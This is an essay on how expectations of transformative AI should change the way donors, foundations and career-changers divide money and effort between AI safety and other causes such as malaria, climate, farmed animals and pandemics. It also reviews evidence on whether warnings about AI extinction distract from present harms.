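| For 3 years, starting now | 97% | 93% | 86% | 75% |
| For 10 years, starting in 4 years | 84% | 64% | 42% | 19% |
| For 50 years, starting now | 63% | 37% | 20% | 10% |
| For 50 years, starting in 20 years | 42% | 14% | 3% | 0.2% |

The hazard, meaning the chance each year that AI makes a project irrelevant, is usually lower than the chance that transformative AI arrives, because AI could transform software and finance without ending malaria. If half of such transitions would make a project irrelevant, a 10% chance of a transition each year gives a hazard of 5%.

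When a donor commits the money also matters. GiveWell aims to grant at least $2.5 billion in new malaria funding from 2027 through 2032. With a 10% hazard, there is a 45% chance that AI will have made a net unnecessary by the end of 2032. A donor who plans to pay for that net in 2032 loses little, because the money can go to something else if AI has ended malaria. A campaign that spends money today on a law that takes effect in 2032 faces the same 45% chance but can't get the money back.

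### Malaria and climate change

Malaria nets need replacing after about three years, so the first row of the table applies to them. The 86% there is probably too low for nets bought today. It is based on a 10% chance each year that AI ends malaria deaths, which would require delivering a cure or vaccine to remote villages as well as inventing one. Children saved by the nets before then would also go on living afterward. Combining the 14% loss in the table with the 8% loss from possible extinction still leaves about 79% of the original value.

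AI could also make global health work more necessary. Coefficient Giving warns that automation may take call-centre and software work away from poorer countries, and that falling tax revenue from wages could weaken their health systems. It may fund research on new tax bases and on social protection that can survive such a shock, through a funding call that offers $10–30 million in total. It acknowledges in the call that the vast majority of its work on health, science and growth isn't focused on transformative AI. Rethink Priorities' *2026 Funding Opportunities* (2025) lists global health and AI among possible research projects costing $30,000 to $60,000 each. These sums are small compared with the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving is sending to GiveWell's recommendations this year.

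Climate work is more exposed because many of the benefits of cutting emissions come decades later. If they begin in 20 years and last for 50, a 10% hazard leaves only 3% of their value, while a 2% hazard leaves 42%. Which hazard is more plausible depends on how fast AI could design power stations and transmission lines and get them built. One commenter on cultured meat expects AI to expand renewable energy rapidly, but Clatterbuck thinks there may be large climate projects for which AI won't be especially useful. Even if AI invented cheap carbon removal, using it would still require factories, energy and permission to operate.

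### Farmed animals

In March 2026, effective altruists spent a week discussing the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals" (EA Forum, *AGI & Animals Debate Week*, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that is capable across a very wide range of tasks. Much of the disagreement was about cultured meat.

*Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI* lists seven conditions that must hold for AGI to solve the problem. Someone has to give it priority, AI has to solve the remaining science, and factories have to produce the meat cheaply. Regulators have to speed up, governments have to lift existing bans, and consumers have to choose the product. All this has to happen together and soon enough to help. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of holding, there would be a 48% chance that all seven held, and at 80% each, the chance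 would be 21%.

The conditions aren't independent, however. One commenter points out that a superintelligence that transformed government could remove both the regulatory delays and the bans. Another notes that a country that bans cultured meat can later lift the ban, so a failure needn't be final. Multiplying seven guesses therefore makes success look less likely than it is.

*AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* puts the chance that AI leads to cultured meat at 80% and the chance that it then supplies most of the world's meat at 40%, for a combined 32%. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog had used 80% and 70%, or 56%. The paper's estimate is lower because it assumes that robots and better biology would make ordinary meat cheaper too. A rich consumer who can buy a year's supply of either kind for about $10 won't choose based on a difference of 25 cents, and only 13% of today's consumers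 say they would prefer cultured meat. That share may rise once cultured meat is familiar and looks exactly like what people already buy. Producers might also switch before consumers do, to avoid disease outbreaks and slaughterhouses.

*The future will be weirder than that* rejects as implausible a future in which AI transforms technology and factory farms carry on. It argues that either AI progress will slow down or superintelligence will change the world so radically that today's lobbying and food regulations lose their force. Many people in AI safety agree, partly because they expect few biological humans to remain. One reply is that powerful people may want to preserve old habits even when they are wasteful. Some American ports still pay dockers whose jobs machines have taken over, and a law could protect farming in the same way.

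A more immediate concern for campaigners is that AI could shorten how long their victories last. A company's promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens could become worthless even if factory farming survives, because the company might go out of business. An evaluation of Anima International's campaigns in Poland assumed that such promises stay relevant for a median of 37 years, but a rough adjustment for AI lowers that to nine. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* therefore suggests favouring work that gets quick results, such as helping shrimp farmers adopt more humane slaughter. It notes that many corporate campaigns take three to five years to make a difference.

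*Input needed AI animal advocacy* goes further and concludes that the patient strategy behind cage-free campaigns, which won promises to be fulfilled almost a decade later, is no longer viable in 2026. The table supports a less pessimistic conclusion. At a 10% hazard, a campaign whose benefits start in four years and last for ten keeps 42% of its value, against 86% for an immediate reform that lasts three years. The slower campaign is still better if, without AI, it would have done more than about twice as much good as the reform for the same money.

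AI also changes which projects are best within the cause. Paying scientists to develop cultured meat loses most of its value if AI will soon do the research faster. Removing barriers to selling cultured meat becomes more valuable, because without a market the technology would go unused. Seven US states have banned or temporarily prohibited it. Up to two billion Muslims may avoid it unless it is halal. A leading Islamic legal academy approved it under certain conditions in 2025, but existing production methods don't yet meet them. Campaigns for better conditions on farms could also become more valuable, since a much richer society could more easily afford the improvements.

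Animal groups have only begun to work through these questions. For 2026, Rethink Priorities planned to spend some of its unrestricted money studying how transformative AI might affect projects that help animals. Major meat producers are already exploring how to use AI on their farms, as *The impacts of AI on animal advocacy* notes.

### Pandemics and nuclear war

AI could make pandemics more likely as well as easier to stop. Clatterbuck gives the example of making it harder to buy the ingredients for biological weapons. These limits now reduce the danger only somewhat, because most people who might want a weapon don't know how to make one. If AI supplies the knowledge, getting the ingredients becomes the main obstacle.

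As a hypothetical example, suppose that someone who attempts an attack has a 1% chance of getting the knowledge and a 50% chance of getting the materials, so 0.5% of attempts succeed. Controls that halve the chance of getting the materials prevent one successful attack in every 400 attempts. If AI raises the chance of getting the knowledge to 20%, the same controls prevent one in every 20, which makes them 20 times as valuable.

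Preventing a nuclear war next year would save people who are alive now, so the prospect of AI weakens the case for it about as little as it weakens the case for saving a child from malaria. It does much more to weaken the case for a treaty that takes 20 years to negotiate. For people who also count future generations, preventing a pandemic or a war is worth less if AI keeps the background risk of extinction high for centuries, because prevention would then secure a shorter future.

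A commenter on the Rethink Priorities analysis thinks that funding for work on extinction risks other than AI has fallen dramatically, although AI may be increasing some of those risks. Clatterbuck replies that if a funder puts all extinction risks in one budget category and holds its total steady, every extra dollar for AI has to come from work on pandemics or nuclear war. The money could instead come from the projects whose value AI has reduced most, in any category.

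### Valuable, but perhaps less so than AI work

Several readers complained that the analysis refutes a claim few people rely on. Hardly any donor needs to believe that bed nets are useless to prefer AI safety. They can prefer it because AI work does more good per dollar, a possibility the analysis doesn't address. Clatterbuck accepts that her question wouldn't be important if AI work always outweighed other projects and never undercut them, but she doubts that this holds in general.

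Another reader suggests that AI might remove 50% to 90% of the expected value of other causes. That would still justify large changes. If an animal campaign did three times as much good per dollar as an AI project before accounting for AI's effects, a 70% loss would reduce that to 0.9 times as much. A donor who cared only about total good should then move money to the AI project, at least until its best opportunities were funded.

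Clatterbuck doesn't replace "useless" with a standard 50% discount, because AI can raise a project's value as well as lower it. Her critic expects that a project that looked great before considering AI will seldom look much better afterwards. Both could be right. Suppose AI reduces the value of eight out of ten equally good projects by 80% and doubles the value of the other two. The average loss is 44%. A funder who applied that average to the whole cause might abandon it, but could do more good than before by assessing each project and moving money into the two that doubled in value.

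Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that people spending to make AI go well should consider both how likely each AI timeline is and how much their work could achieve if it came true. The same reasoning applies to other causes. Someone who sees only a 30% chance that the world will still be recognisable in 15 years can reasonably fund a project that depends on it if success would do more than about 3.3 times as much good as the best project that pays off immediately.

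## Dividing money and people between AI and other causes

The best way to divide $1 billion between AI safety and other causes depends on how much good the next dollar does in each cause, and on how quickly the value of extra money falls as a cause gets more of it. Two donors who agree on the first can still disagree about the split because they disagree on the second.

Suppose every dollar for AI safety does *a* units of good and every dollar for other causes does *b*, however much money each already has. All the money should then go to whichever does more good per dollar. A small rise in *a*, from just below *b* to just above it, would move the whole budget to AI safety, but a much larger rise, from a tenth of *b* to nine tenths, would move none of it.

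In practice donors fund the best opportunities first, so later dollars do less. A common assumption is that good grows with the logarithm of spending, which means that each doubling of a cause's money adds the same amount of good. If AI safety gets x out of a total budget B, the total good is

a ln(x) + b ln(B − x)

At the best split, the next dollar does equally well in both places, so a/x = b/(B − x), and AI's share is

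x/B = a/(a + b)

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, AI gets a third of the money. If new evidence about extinction doubles *a*, AI's share rises to half. Someone who raises their estimate of the risk from 1% to 10%, and so multiplies *a* by ten, should raise AI's share from a third to five sixths.

Returns may fall faster or more slowly than that. If a 1% rise in a cause's money lowers the value of its next dollar by η%, the ratio of AI money to other money should be (a/b)^(1/η), where η = 1 is the logarithmic case. In the table, b stays at 2.

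| η | Fall in the next dollar's value when funding doubles | AI share if a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 75% | 41% | 50% | 59% |

Nobody has measured η for AI safety. Michael Dickens, who reviewed parts of the field for Rethink Priorities, suggests that cost-effectiveness may be inversely proportional to the amount invested, which is the logarithmic case. He guesses that AI aligned with human wishes has a 20% chance of turning out badly for animals, and notes that work on this problem gets much less than 20% as much money as AI safety. In the logarithmic case, if the problem is a fifth as important as AI safety and gets 5% as much money, the next dollar spent on it does four times as much good as the next dollar spent on AI safety. But a 20% chance of a bad outcome doesn't establish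 that the problem is a fifth as important.

The logarithmic formula also gives some money to every cause with any value, because the first dollar to each cause counts as almost infinitely useful. It is therefore a poor guide to whether a cause should get any money, though it is a reasonable guide to adjusting an existing budget.

### Small donors and large foundations

The formula divides all the money given to these causes, but each donor controls only part of it. Suppose other people already give $1 billion to AI safety and $1 billion to global health, returns are logarithmic, *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. The next dollar then does twice as much good in global health as in AI safety. A donor with $1,000 should give all of it to global health, because a gift that small barely changes the returns. If *a* rises to slightly more than 2, the whole $1,000 should go to AI safety. Diminishing returns, the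 usual argument for a portfolio, therefore give a small donor no reason to split a gift.

A foundation with $1 billion brings the total to $3 billion. When a = 1, AI should get $1 billion, which other people already provide, so the foundation should give everything to global health. When a = 2, AI should get $1.5 billion, so the foundation should split its money evenly. When a = 4, AI should get $2 billion, so the foundation should give everything to AI. Between a = 1 and a = 4, AI's share of the total rises from 33% to 67%, while its share of the foundation's budget goes from 0% to 100%.

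Small donors who react to the same news can overshoot. If *a* rises to 2.1, AI needs about $540 million more. If 100,000 people each switch $10,000 to AI, it gets $1 billion. A small gift can also free up a larger funder's money. If the funder would have paid for the project anyway, the donor has in effect paid for whatever the funder supports next. Donors who want to add to AI safety funding should therefore look for work that large funders neglect. Dickens thinks this includes getting safety policies adopted, which by his rough estimate receives less than a tenth as much money as research.

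### Whether anyone can be neutral about AI

Some longtermists argue that almost everyone who shares their values should work on AI, because nobody can be neutral about it:

1. People who care about the far future want humanity to survive and want good things to multiply.
2. Superintelligence could end humanity or greatly speed up that growth.
3. No other cause has such large possible gains and losses.
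4. So AI work does more good than the next-best cause, even after its returns have fallen.

The argument applies to people with very different views about AI. Someone who thinks aligning superintelligence is impossible can work to prevent its development, and someone who thinks alignment is easy can work on who controls the superintelligence.

The weak step is from the third claim to the fourth. The third is about how much is at stake, and the fourth is about what one more dollar or worker achieves. If the weights are Toby Ord's risk estimates, one in ten for AI and one in 30 for engineered pandemics, and returns are logarithmic, pandemics should get a quarter of the money spent on the two. People who favour concentrating on AI reply that Ord overestimates the risk from pandemics, since humanity might recover from as few as 1,000 survivors. If the risk from AI is actually 100 times as large,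 pandemics should get about 1%. So the dispute is largely about the risk of extinction from pandemics, and a high estimate of AI risk can't settle it.

### Dividing money between moral views

Simply averaging across moral views gives donors no reason to spread their giving, though people who are unsure whether future generations or animals count often take that uncertainty as one. Suppose a donor gives a 60% probability to a view on which a dollar for AI safety is worth 100 and a dollar for malaria nets is worth 1, and a 40% probability to a view on which they are worth 1 and 3. The average is 60.4 for AI safety and 1.8 for nets, so AI safety gets everything, and it still would if the first view had a probability of only 5%. The view with the largest numbers determines the result, yet there is no agreed way to compare the 100 on one moral theory with the 3 on another.

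Worldview diversification avoids that comparison. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, adopted it in 2016. A funder divides its budget among worldviews according to how plausible each one is, and spends each share on what that worldview rates highest. Suppose half goes to an impersonal view, 30% to a view that counts only people now alive, and 20% to a view that gives priority to animals. On the earlier estimates for people now alive, malaria nets rank above AI safety if the extinction risk is 1% a decade and below it if the risk is 10%. A funder who raised its risk estimate from 1% to 10% would therefore raise AI's share of the budget from 50% to 80% in a single step. If the estimate then rose to 20%, the share might not change.

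Nick Bostrom has proposed a moral parliament, in which each moral view gets delegates in proportion to its probability and the delegates bargain. Longtermist delegates who expect transformative AI soon could take most of this year's budget in exchange for leaving later budgets to the others, a trade that fixed shares rule out. But the later budgets may be worth little if AI has transformed the world by then, so the other delegates should demand something now.

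A small donor can split $1,000 between worldviews to be fair to each, although this doesn't raise the returns. The donor could also look at how everyone's money is divided. Someone who wants a fifth of the total to go to animals, and sees that animals get a tenth, should give them the whole $1,000.

### Careers and expertise

A person's career is harder to split between causes than a budget, and people differ in what they are good at. Suppose an epidemiologist could do five units of work on pandemics or two on AI, while an engineer could do one on pandemics or six on AI. If the units matter equally, the epidemiologist should work on pandemics and the engineer on AI. The epidemiologist should switch only if a unit of AI work matters more than 2.5 times as much as a unit of pandemic work. Other people have different thresholds, so as the estimate of AI risk rises, people should move into AI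 a few at a time, even though each of them switches completely.

80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, thinks fit matters less than this suggests. Its job board manager argues in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that fit usually depends on the type of role rather than the cause, since every cause needs operations, strategy and communications. This argument is persuasive for operations managers, but much less so for people with cause-specific skills, such as specialists in mosquito control.

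A foundation also has to consider expertise that would be hard to recover. If it leaves a field, researchers find other jobs and organisations close. If rebuilding the field would cost $50 million and there is a 20% chance that the foundation will want to return, it is worth spending up to $10 million to keep the field going, even before counting the good the work itself does. A small donor can't sustain a whole field but may be able to keep one small organisation open.

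80,000 Hours has shifted its own focus to AI in stages. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but covered many others. In 2025, it directed its proactive effort to AI because it thought companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, and laws and norms were not yet fixed (*We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). It acknowledged that other areas would become more neglected and that the shift might not work out. In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) called risks from advanced AI the most pressing problems "by a considerable margin" and noted that only a few thousand people work on them.

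In July 2026 it stopped advertising mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. It kept junior jobs in those fields, mainly because they teach skills that people could later use on AI, and it kept jobs in biosecurity and nuclear security. It accepted that work on other causes is much more tractable, but judged that AI's greater urgency and importance outweighed this. About 88% of the board's users since the 2025 change had clicked only or mostly on jobs related to transformative AI. That is weak evidence of how many people changed their minds, since an organisation that promotes AI careers attracts people who want them.

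### Where the money has gone

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gave these figures for its commitments:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

Coefficient Giving moved about $1 billion across all causes in 2025. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) roughly estimates that half went to global catastrophic risks, 35% to global health and 10% to animals. This year, Coefficient Giving will grant $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations alone. Its AI budget has roughly tripled, but AI's share of its giving has probably risen only from about 35% to somewhat under half.

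Some of Coefficient Giving's AI spending also pays for malaria nets. When it invests in a for-profit AI or biosecurity company, it donates the shares by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial stake in the AI policies it funds. By the end of 2027, it expects to have invested hundreds of millions of dollars in this way, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

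Moore follows more than 70 organisations, which together moved about $2 billion in 2025, up from $1.2 billion. About 50% went to global health, 30% to catastrophic risks (up from 20%), 10% to animals and 5% to climate change. Excluding Coefficient Giving, the share for catastrophic risks fell from about 20% to 10%, though the amount was roughly $100 million in both years. So nearly all of the shift towards catastrophic risks came from Coefficient Giving.

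Effective altruists would divide the money more evenly. In a 2024 survey, about 1,850 of them rated causes, and AI risks tied with global health for first place. On average, they would give about 37% of resources to near-term work for humans, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to near-term work for animals. The most engaged would give longtermist causes 39%. Actual funding differs most from these preferences for animals, which get less than half of what respondents would give them. The survey predates the AI progress of 2025 and 2026, so AI might now rank higher.

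For AI safety as a whole, the funders in Manifund's table gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving's share falls from over 70% to a little more than half. These totals include some double counting and many estimates, and they leave out what AI companies and governments spend on their own research. Even the 2024 total must have been higher than the figure of just over $100 million cited in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten; Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), because Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million that year. Jones's lowest recommendation for the United States, 1% of GDP a year, is about 170 times what these funders expect to give in 2026, compared with about 3,000 times the $100 million figure.

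The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, accounts for an uncertain $250 million of the 2026 total. In March OpenAI said the foundation would invest at least $1 billion over the next year in areas ranging from curing diseases to "AI resilience", as the start of a $25 billion commitment. In June the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them. Its resilience programme also covers subjects such as AI's effect on young people.

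Much larger sums may come from AI company staff. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth. Investors valued the company at $965 billion at the time. Employees have also committed shares, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge to Donate 80% of Wealth as AI Risks Mount* (2026). A pledge to give doesn't commit the donor to a date or a cause. Moore expects many of these new donors to consider effective giving but is unsure how much money will appear.

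### Whether other catastrophic risks lost out

GiveWell moved about $200 million a year from 2021 and $490 million in 2025, so global health funding has grown. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants have increased fivefold since 2024. These figures don't fit the claim, made by some effective altruists, that funding for non-AI catastrophic risks has fallen sharply while global health funding has held steady.

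*Historical EA funding data* (2025), an independent attempt to add up the grants, at first found a steady decline in all effective altruist funding after 2022. Its author withdrew that conclusion after readers supplied missing data. A quick breakdown of Open Philanthropy's grants showed that funding for AI had risen, while funding for other catastrophic risks was about the same as in the previous five years.

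The complaint still has some basis. Commenters there pointed out that ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after disasters such as nuclear war, had to downsize massively, and that two research centres on global catastrophes had also shrunk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large funder of this work, gave about 86% of its 2025 money to AI and 7% to biosecurity. The most likely explanation is that funders have protected or expanded biosecurity while small organisations working on nuclear war and on catastrophes in general have lost support, though no published total for nuclear risk funding confirms this. Those organisations are worth considering for a small donor, because $50,000 would make much more difference there than in a field expected to receive $1.85 billion.

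### Giving now or later

A donor who invests for a year before giving multiplies the good done by

(1 + r) × (1 − h) × g

where r is the return on the investment, h is the chance that AI makes the money useless in the meantime, and g is the value of the next dollar a year from now relative to today. With a 7% return, a 2% hazard and no change in opportunities, waiting gains about 5%. With a 10% hazard it loses about 4%. Short timelines alone can therefore reverse the decision, although by a small amount.

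Other donors' plans matter more. If funding for AI safety doubles next year and returns are logarithmic, g is 0.5 and waiting loses about half the money's value. Nan Ransohoff estimates that donors hold roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets and could spend $37–100 billion a year. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) uses these figures to model how much could reach AI safety. If 5% of the $37 billion did, it would equal everything that Manifund's funders expect to give this year.

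Coefficient Giving is spending now partly for this reason. Organisations need time to hire and expand, so it thinks money received today is worth more than money that arrives in two years. It also wants the field to be able to use the new donors' money well.

Saving makes sense if the money would otherwise go to poor projects. Brooks (2026), in *We’re building grantmaking.ai*, warns that the field has too few grantmakers to spend the expected billions well, and Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main thing holding it back. Yet good small projects go without money. Brooks's project then ran a grant round in which reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, but the $1 million available paid for only 33. A donor who lacks the time to judge projects can pay someone to do it, which also helps later donors.

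Saving is also reasonable for someone who expects much better information soon. With a 10% hazard and a 7% return, next year's opportunities would need to be about 4% better than today's to justify waiting. Donors with large holdings of company shares may have to wait until they can sell them.

Giving early doesn't help if the work it funds produces results too late. Dickens believes much current safety work is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away, but forecasts give a 25–75% chance that it arrives within five to ten years. He favours activities that could help sooner, such as drafting legislation and briefing officials.

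### When safety work speeds up AI

More money for AI safety could do harm if it speeds up the development of dangerous systems, and the field's early history gives this worry some support. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, recount that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 to accelerate the development of AGI, and that it turned to the dangers in 2005. He later introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, his institute's main donor, who became DeepMind's first investor. Dickens adds that talking about AI's importance has encouraged people to build it. He still favours advocacy, but wants it to stress that AI is dangerous.

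Suppose each month of extra preparation lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. A project that lowers the risk by 0.05 points but brings dangerous AI forward by a month would then do more harm than good. If it brought dangerous AI forward by only a day, the harm would be about 0.003 points, and the project would be well worth funding.

How much a project speeds up AI development depends on what it does and when. In 2010, when hardly anyone was funding AGI, one introduction to an investor could matter a great deal, though DeepMind might have found the money elsewhere. Today, a $1 million safety grant adds almost nothing to the resources of an industry in which one company is worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But a safety technique that also makes models more useful can still have a large effect, because every developer can copy it. Tests for dangerous capabilities and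 work on the security of AI systems carry less of this risk, and drafting safety laws may slow development.

The objection therefore gives donors a reason to be selective within AI safety. It would justify leaving the field only if they couldn't tell which projects speed up AI and expected the harm to outweigh the benefit on average. The same concern applies to careers. 80,000 Hours lists jobs at AI companies among those where people can accidentally do a lot of harm, so someone who takes one to reduce extinction risk should consider how much their work would also help the company build more powerful models.

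## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from other harms

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Critics answered that such warnings distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost privacy. They included Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on the harms of large language models, and Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, which builds such models.

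People who call talk of extinction a distraction are making a causal claim, that it reduces the attention given to present harms, and a value judgement, that this makes things worse. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% could accept the causal claim and welcome the shift in attention, while someone who puts it at 0.01% would call the same shift a waste. Warnings about extinction could also take lawmakers' time away from present harms without reducing public concern about those harms or grants to address them, so each effect needs its own evidence.

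In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the argument from newspapers and blogs. On their reading, the argument is that talk of extinction raises investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer those debates towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. They think ChatGPT explains the investment better. They also note that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates while playing risks down, so executives hardly need talk of extinction to do so. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction is possible. Uuk isn't a neutral judge, because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023.

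### What extinction headlines do to public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from three experiments in Hoes and Gilardi's (2025) *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across topics.

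Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome is within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 points in June.

If talk of extinction drew public concern away from present harms, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings of those harms. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's. The adjusted P-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of comparisons.

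| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

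Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only one that is clearly more than noise. The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. It didn't recur in June, when the data were consistent with anything from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The average of the two results is a drop of roughly 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would be small even if it were real. But the June experiment had no British participants, so a larger effect in Britain is still possible.

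In the June experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. This is surprising if one of them is human extinction, but a ten-point scale cannot show that one outcome is thousands of times as bad as another.

The experiments have clear limits. Reading five headlines once is very different from following years of coverage, and members of the public who take online surveys are not legislators. Participants could also worry about extinction without giving up their concern about bias, whereas an editor with space for one AI story has to choose. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of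 present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, similarly takes the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### News coverage

Extinction has received a small share of press coverage of AI's harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that reported a negative impact of AI, about 51% covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, about 33% covered legal and rights issues such as privacy and discrimination, 7% covered existential risks, and 2% covered environmental damage.

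Even if every article on existential risk had replaced one about another harm, the other harms would have lost only about 7% of their coverage. The percentages are rough, because the model put about 15% of a test sample into plainly wrong categories and the researchers couldn't collect most articles behind paywalls. Still, if the press had been preoccupied with extinction, errors of that size would be unlikely to hide it. *Disappointment or hype?*, a 2026 study of three leading US dailies, also concludes that they emphasise everyday uses and current impacts over speculative futures.

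The average hides a difference between right- and left-leaning outlets. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks in 9.1% of their articles and environmental risks in 0.7%. For left-leaning outlets, the figures were 6.8% and 2.4%. The outlets' politics are a simpler explanation for this pattern than crowding out, though crowding out would produce it too. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) also reports that when right-leaning US outlets covered AI safety failures, they concentrated on mass harm and extinction, while left-leaning ones wrote about unreliable chatbots with weak safeguards.

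These counts stop almost two years before the most intense episode so far, in September 2026, when two Anthropic researchers warned that AI could lead to human extinction. Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) describes the reaction in Washington, and Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) reports that a growing number of lawmakers called for new rules. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) objected that Congress could use existing laws instead of panicking, and suggested that AI companies might want a slowdown because they are spending money so fast. The episode shows that extinction warnings can hold lawmakers' attention for a week, but whether other AI harms get less attention as a result depends on what the lawmakers do next.

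### What lawmakers have done

The US government continued to address present harms after the extinction warnings of spring 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, had worried that extinction would take up legislators' attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Arvind Narayanan, who once made the distraction argument, now says he was wrong. He thinks the order was one of many cases in which people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms helped each other's causes, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

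Some evidence from Britain supports the other side. At the AI Safety Summit it hosted in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said existing national and international processes were better suited to present harms. This division of work is reasonable if those processes do address those harms. The House of Lords later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

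American states have passed far more AI laws than Congress, and few of the state laws concern extinction. In 2026, 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July, according to Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Fourteen regulate companion chatbots, and at least six restrict how health insurers use AI. Only Illinois passed a law in that period on catastrophic risks from the most capable models, becoming the third state to do so after California and New York, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*.

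Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against one present harm, discrimination by algorithms. Colorado, for example, greatly weakened its 2024 law. Talk of extinction is unlikely to have caused this. An order from President Trump in December 2025 had set up a task force to challenge state AI laws it considered burdensome, while exempting areas such as child safety. Brennen thinks this pressure may have influenced which laws states passed. The Trump administration also opposed state laws on the most capable models, so its pressure did not favor those laws either.

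The number of laws is an imperfect measure of attention, since one disputed bill on catastrophic risk can take more of a legislature's time than ten on chatbots. It also leaves out who shaped the debate. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. This supports the critics' complaint that executives dominate the discussion, although it doesn't show that talk of extinction was the reason they were invited.

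### Searches and grants

Swoboda and colleagues also rely on a late-2023 analysis of how interest in present harms, and funding for work on them, changed after that spring's warnings. It used Google search data from January 2022 onwards for 14 topics, including "algorithmic bias", Gebru and the Algorithmic Justice League. Because a new chatbot could increase searches for all AI topics at once, the analysis adjusted for general interest in AI before estimating how searches about extinction affected searches for each topic.

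Search interest in extinction seemed to raise interest in two topics and lower it in two, while its effect on the other ten was unclear. For each standard deviation of extra interest in extinction, interest in copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, the largest drop, and interest in "AI ethics" fell by 0.1. These estimates assume that nothing else affected both kinds of search, an assumption described in the analysis as unrealistic. The same method implied that interest in extinction lowers interest in Paul Christiano by 0.1, although he is one of the people best known for warning about AI, so an effect of that size probably means little.

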